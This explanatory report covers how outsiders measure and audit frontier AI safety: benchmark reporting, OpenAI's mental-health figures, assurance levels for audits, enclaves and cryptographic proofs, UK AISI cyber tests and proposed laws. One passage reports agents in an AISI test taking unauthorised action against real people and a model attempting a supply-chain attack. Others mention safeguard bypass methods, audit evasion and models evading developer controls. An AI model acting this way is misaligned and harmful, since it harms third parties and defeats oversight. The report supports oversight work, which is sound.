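*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with both images and text. Of these, 52 had no human baseline. Only one of the other 49 stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Without the time limit, a reader can't tell whether people scored badly because the questions were hard or because they had to rush.

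Frontier developers have also been inconsistent in what they report about their evaluations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of their reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many others appeared in only some reports, and a few appeared in none.

A model that beats people on a test is also not always safer. Developers test models on chemistry and biology partly to find out whether the models could help someone make a weapon, and a model that outscores experts on such a test may be more dangerous than one that fails it.

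### Rates that only the developer can calculate

OpenAI has some of the usage data that outsiders lack, and has published a few results. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that these would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

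These figures do not measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been ill without it, and it may have helped some of them. Estimating its effect would require comparing them with similar people who do not use it.

The figures are also sensitive to small errors in detection, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that found 90% of them would flag 630. If it also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users, it would add 999 false alarms, and an uncorrected estimate would be more than twice the true share. Outsiders can't check for such errors because they don't have the conversations.

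OpenAI also measured how much an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had reduced responses that broke its guidelines. It did this in three ways:

| Type of conversation | Automated test | Clinicians' ratings | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% fewer (from 73% to 8% of responses) | 39% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% fewer (from 23% to 9%) | 52% fewer | 65% fewer |
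| Emotional reliance on AI | 94% fewer (from 50% to 3%) | 42% fewer | About 80% fewer |

The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the previous GPT-5, so the columns may not match. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, and a different panel might have produced different figures.

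OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the test's 8% error rate, the new model would give 8,000 bad responses per billion messages, but the true number could be much lower.

The last column is closest to what an outsider needs, but OpenAI did not publish the rates used to calculate it. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% of responses or from 1% to 0.35%. With the starting rate and the number of conversations, outsiders could estimate how many bad responses remained, though they would still have to rely on OpenAI's counts.

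All three comparisons are between models. To find out whether ChatGPT responds better than people do, outsiders could write realistic messages, collect replies from the model and from trained crisis-line volunteers, and ask clinicians to rate the replies without knowing which came from the model. They would not need OpenAI's data. The ratings would show whose replies clinicians preferred, but not whether the replies kept anyone safe.

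### Incident counts

Outsiders have also tried to collect reports of harm themselves. The AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports and volunteers, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They explain that such a count combines three quantities:

reported incidents = harm per use × amount of use × share of harms reported

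If use triples and journalists become twice as likely to report a harm, the number of reported harms will rise sixfold even though the system is no more dangerous. If the system also causes half as many harms per use, the number will still triple.

A database of this kind can miss many incidents. Abraham and colleagues searched the database for incidents involving self-driving cars from July 2014 to February 2025 and found 75. In the federal reports, IIHS found 977 involving Level 4 vehicles in just three and a half years. Many of those were minor, but harmful chatbot conversations are probably even less likely to make the news than minor robotaxi collisions.

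For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues could at least divide by the mileage reported to California. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), they had to estimate use from the number of people who bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Bookmarks indicate interest in a tool but don't measure how many fakes people made with it.

They concluded that current reporting can't establish exact risks and proposed that expert panels classify each type of harm by stage, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". These classifications could help a regulator decide when to act, but they can't show whether a model does less harm than people.

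Lawsuits can reveal individual harms. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* says that a court has combined a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intend to file more. The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers and publicity as well as on harm, so it can't be used to calculate how often harm occurs. But a well-documented case can show testers what kind of conversation to try.

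### Models that change between test and use

Results from a September 2025 test of GPT-5 on conversations about psychosis or mania would soon have been outdated, because the October version, also called GPT-5, did far better than the earlier one in OpenAI's automated test. OpenAI had also started moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so testing a single model might not show what responses a ChatGPT user would receive.

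Slow publication adds to the problem. OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, and R&D World was already calling it an "older" model by the time the emergency study appeared. A newer model is usually more accurate, but it isn't necessarily safer in every kind of conversation.

Retesting a model is much easier than retesting a car, however. After Waymo changes its software, outsiders have to wait for its cars to drive millions more miles, but they can send an updated AI model the same prompts again within hours. If a model failed on 8% of 1,000 hard prompts, outsiders would have about a 90% chance of detecting an update that raised the failure rate to 12%. They should test the product the public uses and record the date and version of each test. They should also keep some of the prompts secret, because a developer that knew them all could train the model to pass the test without making it safer elsewhere.

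## Auditing frontier AI developers with access to confidential records

Only the developer can see how people use its model, what its internal tests found and which models it has not released. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine this information under confidentiality and publish their conclusions. The auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims, and judge its practices against the law, industry standards and its own policies. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand for audits.

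### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves:

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment |
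| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Part of the model's internal workings; samples of training and testing logs; safety cases; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised chips |
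| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors look mainly for mistakes and carelessness, and assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. From AAL-3 upwards, they also look for deception, and someone other than the company has to pay them.

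The paper's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing assessments at AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought the top levels might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers.

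### Auditing a claim about medical advice

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of medical conversations, while clinicians answering similar questions do so in 2%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

An AAL-1 auditor could repeat the developer's test, add new questions and see how the chatbot behaves without its safety filters. If the chatbot's true rate of dangerous advice were 10% rather than 1%, the auditor would almost certainly notice. But the audit covers one system, and the developer may run several. If 80% of medical conversations go to a cheaper model that gives dangerous advice 3% of the time, the overall rate is 2.6%, which is higher than the clinicians' rate. An auditor who tested only the flagship model could correctly confirm its 1% rate and still mislead readers. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which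 a correct finding about one part leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole.

An AAL-2 auditor would check that the audited model is the one the public uses, rerun a sample of the developer's tests and ask staff whether they had dropped any unflattering tests. For this claim, the auditor would also need a random sample of real medical conversations. About 1,800 conversations with the chatbot and 1,800 with clinicians would give an 80% chance of showing that a 1% rate is lower than a 2% rate. At ten minutes each, experts would need about 600 hours to grade them. That would cost $120,000 at $200 an hour, a small part of the price of an AAL-2 audit.

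An AAL-2 auditor still has to trust that the developer supplied a fair sample. At AAL-3 the auditor could draw the sample directly from the live records and repeat the exercise whenever the model changed. At AAL-4 the auditor could also rule out more elaborate tricks, such as a second chatbot whose conversations never reach the records.

However, the developer's records cover only its own model, so no level of access to them provides the 2% figure for clinicians. The auditor can examine how the developer recruited and tested the clinicians, or run a new comparison if the developer's was poor. The audit also covers only the advice and doesn't measure harm to patients.

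### What outside evaluators do now

Most outside evaluators have no more access than an ordinary customer, according to Brundage and colleagues' review of current practice. A few, including government institutes, have seen internal documents or the model's written reasoning. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, although each has a commercial interest in how the other looks.

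Developers choose whether to be audited. They usually grant special access under confidential contracts, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Some evaluators also depend on the developer for funding. As with audits of self-driving cars, readers can't tell how many unfavourable results stayed private. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors be able to count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors can.

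Published results can be hard to interpret even when the evaluator is free to report them. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports that the OpenAI model solved 39% of its "hard" challenges but only 30% of its "medium" ones, and none of its "elite" ones. The labels don't consistently rank the tasks by difficulty for this model, so readers need to know what the tasks involved.

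### The UK's tests of OpenAI models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has some of the best access of any outsider. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its completed attempts. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

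OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in its *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, and it later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. According to OpenAI, a model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy tests something close to the second ability. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's rating of both models.

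This finding depended on special access, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and with its cyber safeguards switched off. An outsider with an ordinary account might have seen the model refuse to attack the network, but could not have told whether it was capable of the attack.

A success also proves more than a failure. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, AISI can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into this network at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't show that it could never break in, because it might succeed with more time or better tools. AISI has found that models appear more capable when testers give them more computing power. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra only from 10 to 13 November, so the model would have looked incapable of any attack that needed a week.

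The result therefore confirms that the models are dangerous without safeguards, but it leaves open how safe they are in public use. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The harm done by the public version depends on three quantities:

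successful attacks = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × share that then succeed

AISI's test provides evidence only about how often attempts succeed once they get past the safeguards. In a hypothetical example, criminals make 10,000 attempts a month, and 80% of those that get past the safeguards succeed. Eight attacks a month would succeed if the safeguards stopped 99.9% of attempts, and 800 would succeed if they stopped 90%, but the test result would be the same in both cases.

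An outsider can estimate how often the safeguards fail by attacking them. AISI does this too, and in February 2026 it described an automated method of getting past the best-defended systems. Only the developer can count attempts at misuse, and even it will miss people who disguise their aims.

### Security risks from giving auditors access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. A thief who copies a model can run it without the developer's safeguards, and every auditor's account or laptop is another possible route for theft. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

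Evaluators can also cause harm. AISI found that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It disclosed the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through the software supply chain, and changed its test security. If this can happen at a specialist government institute, a developer can reasonably ask a small audit firm how it will contain a dangerous model.

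Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, look for a way to manage these risks without shutting evaluators out. Their paper, for the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier developers. Google supported the project. The paper distinguishes three depths of access:

- **Black-box access** lets the evaluator send queries and read the answers.
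- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view inside the model, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words.
- **White-box access** includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its design and its training data.

Hurel and colleagues match six types of access with seven security risks, including model theft, stolen login details and access that outlasts the evaluation. They propose technical, procedural and contractual protections, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each. Two of their principles are to give evaluators only the access they need and to end it on a fixed date.

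These principles remove much of the security objection to auditing the claim about medical advice. The auditor needs conversations and a way to query the model, but not the weights, so the audit adds little risk of model theft. The conversations contain users' private health details, but the developer could remove names and let the auditor read the rest on a monitored computer in a locked room. Companies considering a merger already use similar "clean rooms" to examine each other's secrets.

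When auditors work on the developer's premises, its staff might also see secret test questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the developer can't observe or influence. Confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold simple totals, such as the number of medical conversations per month, just as it is for robotaxi mileage.

### Running a test inside attested hardware

An auditor and a developer can run a test without showing each other their secrets if they use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. They would proceed as follows:

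1. The developer sends the enclave an encrypted copy of the model, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions.
2. The chip issues an attestation, a statement of exactly which program is in the enclave, signed with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Each side checks the attestation and, if it is correct, releases the key to its own data.
4. The enclave runs the test and reveals only the score.

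Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic, AISI and the privacy-software nonprofit OpenMined have tried this approach on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. The computing should cost little more than it does for an ordinary test, because the chip runs at close to its normal speed. Most of the expense is engineering, particularly for a large model that runs across many chips.

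Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since a flaw in the hardware could let the owner read the questions or change the score. The attestation also covers only the model that was tested. To show that customers get the same model, the developer would have to run its public service on attested hardware too. Even then, the auditor's choice of questions would limit what the score could show.

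### Proving a score cryptographically

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data that went into it. The proof is checked mathematically, so the checker doesn't have to trust the chip.

The developer first publishes a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the code. The developer then runs the model on an agreed set of questions and scores the answers with an agreed program. Finally, it generates a proof that the stated score came from the model with the published hash. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the model.

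Most of the expense is in generating the proof, which takes far more computing than running the model. If it took 10,000 times as much, a test that cost $10 to run would cost $100,000 to prove. Brundage and colleagues assign cryptographic records of training and other computing to AAL-3 and AAL-4, the levels they consider out of reach today.

The proof covers only what a computer calculated, so if clinicians grade the medical advice, it doesn't cover their judgement. If a second AI model grades the advice, the proof shows that the model gave those marks, but not that the marks were correct.

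A developer could also mislead people with valid proofs by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice 2% of the time and the developer tests it on 20 sets of 500 random questions. The chatbot has a 74% chance of giving dangerous advice on 1% or less of the questions in at least one set. The developer could publish the proof for that set and never mention the other 19. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the questions after the developer has published the model's hash, and both sides should agree beforehand to report the result.

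### Sampling records that the developer can't change

Hashes can also stop a developer from altering its records once it knows which ones the auditor wants to see:

1. Each day, the developer calculates a hash of every conversation. It then combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair and repeats this until only one is left.
2. It gives the auditor that final hash and the number of conversations.
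3. Weeks later, the auditor picks conversations at random.
4. The developer hands them over with the other hashes needed to recalculate the final one, about 20 per conversation if there were a million that day. If it has changed a conversation, the final hash won't match.

If the developer had altered 1% of its records after the first day, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of exposing the change. An ordinary computer can hash a million conversations quickly, so the main expense is still paying experts to grade the sample. The auditor sees the sampled conversations, but the developer can keep the rest secret.

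This method can't show that the records were complete, because the developer could leave out embarrassing conversations before hashing them. An auditor could look for omissions by using the chatbot through ordinary accounts and later checking that those conversations appear in the records. To make a 2% rate of dangerous advice look like 1%, the developer would have to leave out about half of the dangerous conversations, or 1% of the total. If the auditor had held 300 conversations, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was missing. But the auditor's conversations would have to resemble those of real users closely enough that the developer couldn't identify them and the chatbot gave dangerous advice at the same rate in both.

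Germer (2026) makes a related argument about the law in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*. Germer wants developers to record events as they happen and auditors to be truly independent, because otherwise oversight "begins too late".

### Legal duties in California, the EU and Congress

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. It doesn't require an audit. The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, and it allows the European Commission to demand access and appoint independent experts to evaluate the models on its behalf. A voluntary EU code of practice sets out how developers can comply.

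These rules also differ in the harms they cover. Brundage and colleagues sort risks into four categories: misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security and social harms such as emotional dependence or self-harm. They judge that the EU code covers the first three fully and the fourth partly. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out social harms, although harm to distressed users is a main subject of OpenAI's published safety figures.

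The main proposal for compulsory audits in the US Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. It would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That earlier draft called for audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

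*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate bill that senators drafted in September. The bill would give AI companies a legal duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

Anthropic circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

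That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. A chatbot whose medical advice killed 1,000 people a year in separate cases would not qualify. The FRONTIER Act also focuses on catastrophic risk. So even if Congress passed one of these bills, auditors might never have to check a claim that a chatbot gives safer advice than clinicians.

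### Whether evaluators should need a licence

Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, includes standards or licensing for evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that without such requirements, auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI audits, objects that Anthropic's bill would override state laws without creating a federal system that could adapt.

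Anthropic's draft would allow developers to pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but evaluators who hope to be hired again would still have a reason to please the developer. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when financial auditors depend on a few large clients.

One argument against licensing is that few organisations can yet evaluate a frontier model well, and a slow or badly designed licence could keep out capable newcomers. Another is that a government could abuse its power over licences to punish a developer it disliked. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its bill partly to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it.

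Brundage and colleagues suggest having a nonprofit body oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation and with standards approved by the government. The United States already oversees the auditors of public companies in this way. Politicians would have less direct influence over individual decisions, though they could still put pressure on the body through its standards.

An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's proposals "sensible policies". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise the draft after the criticism. According to Hashim, Anthropic firmly promised to revise the wording on state laws, but its head of federal affairs only suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.
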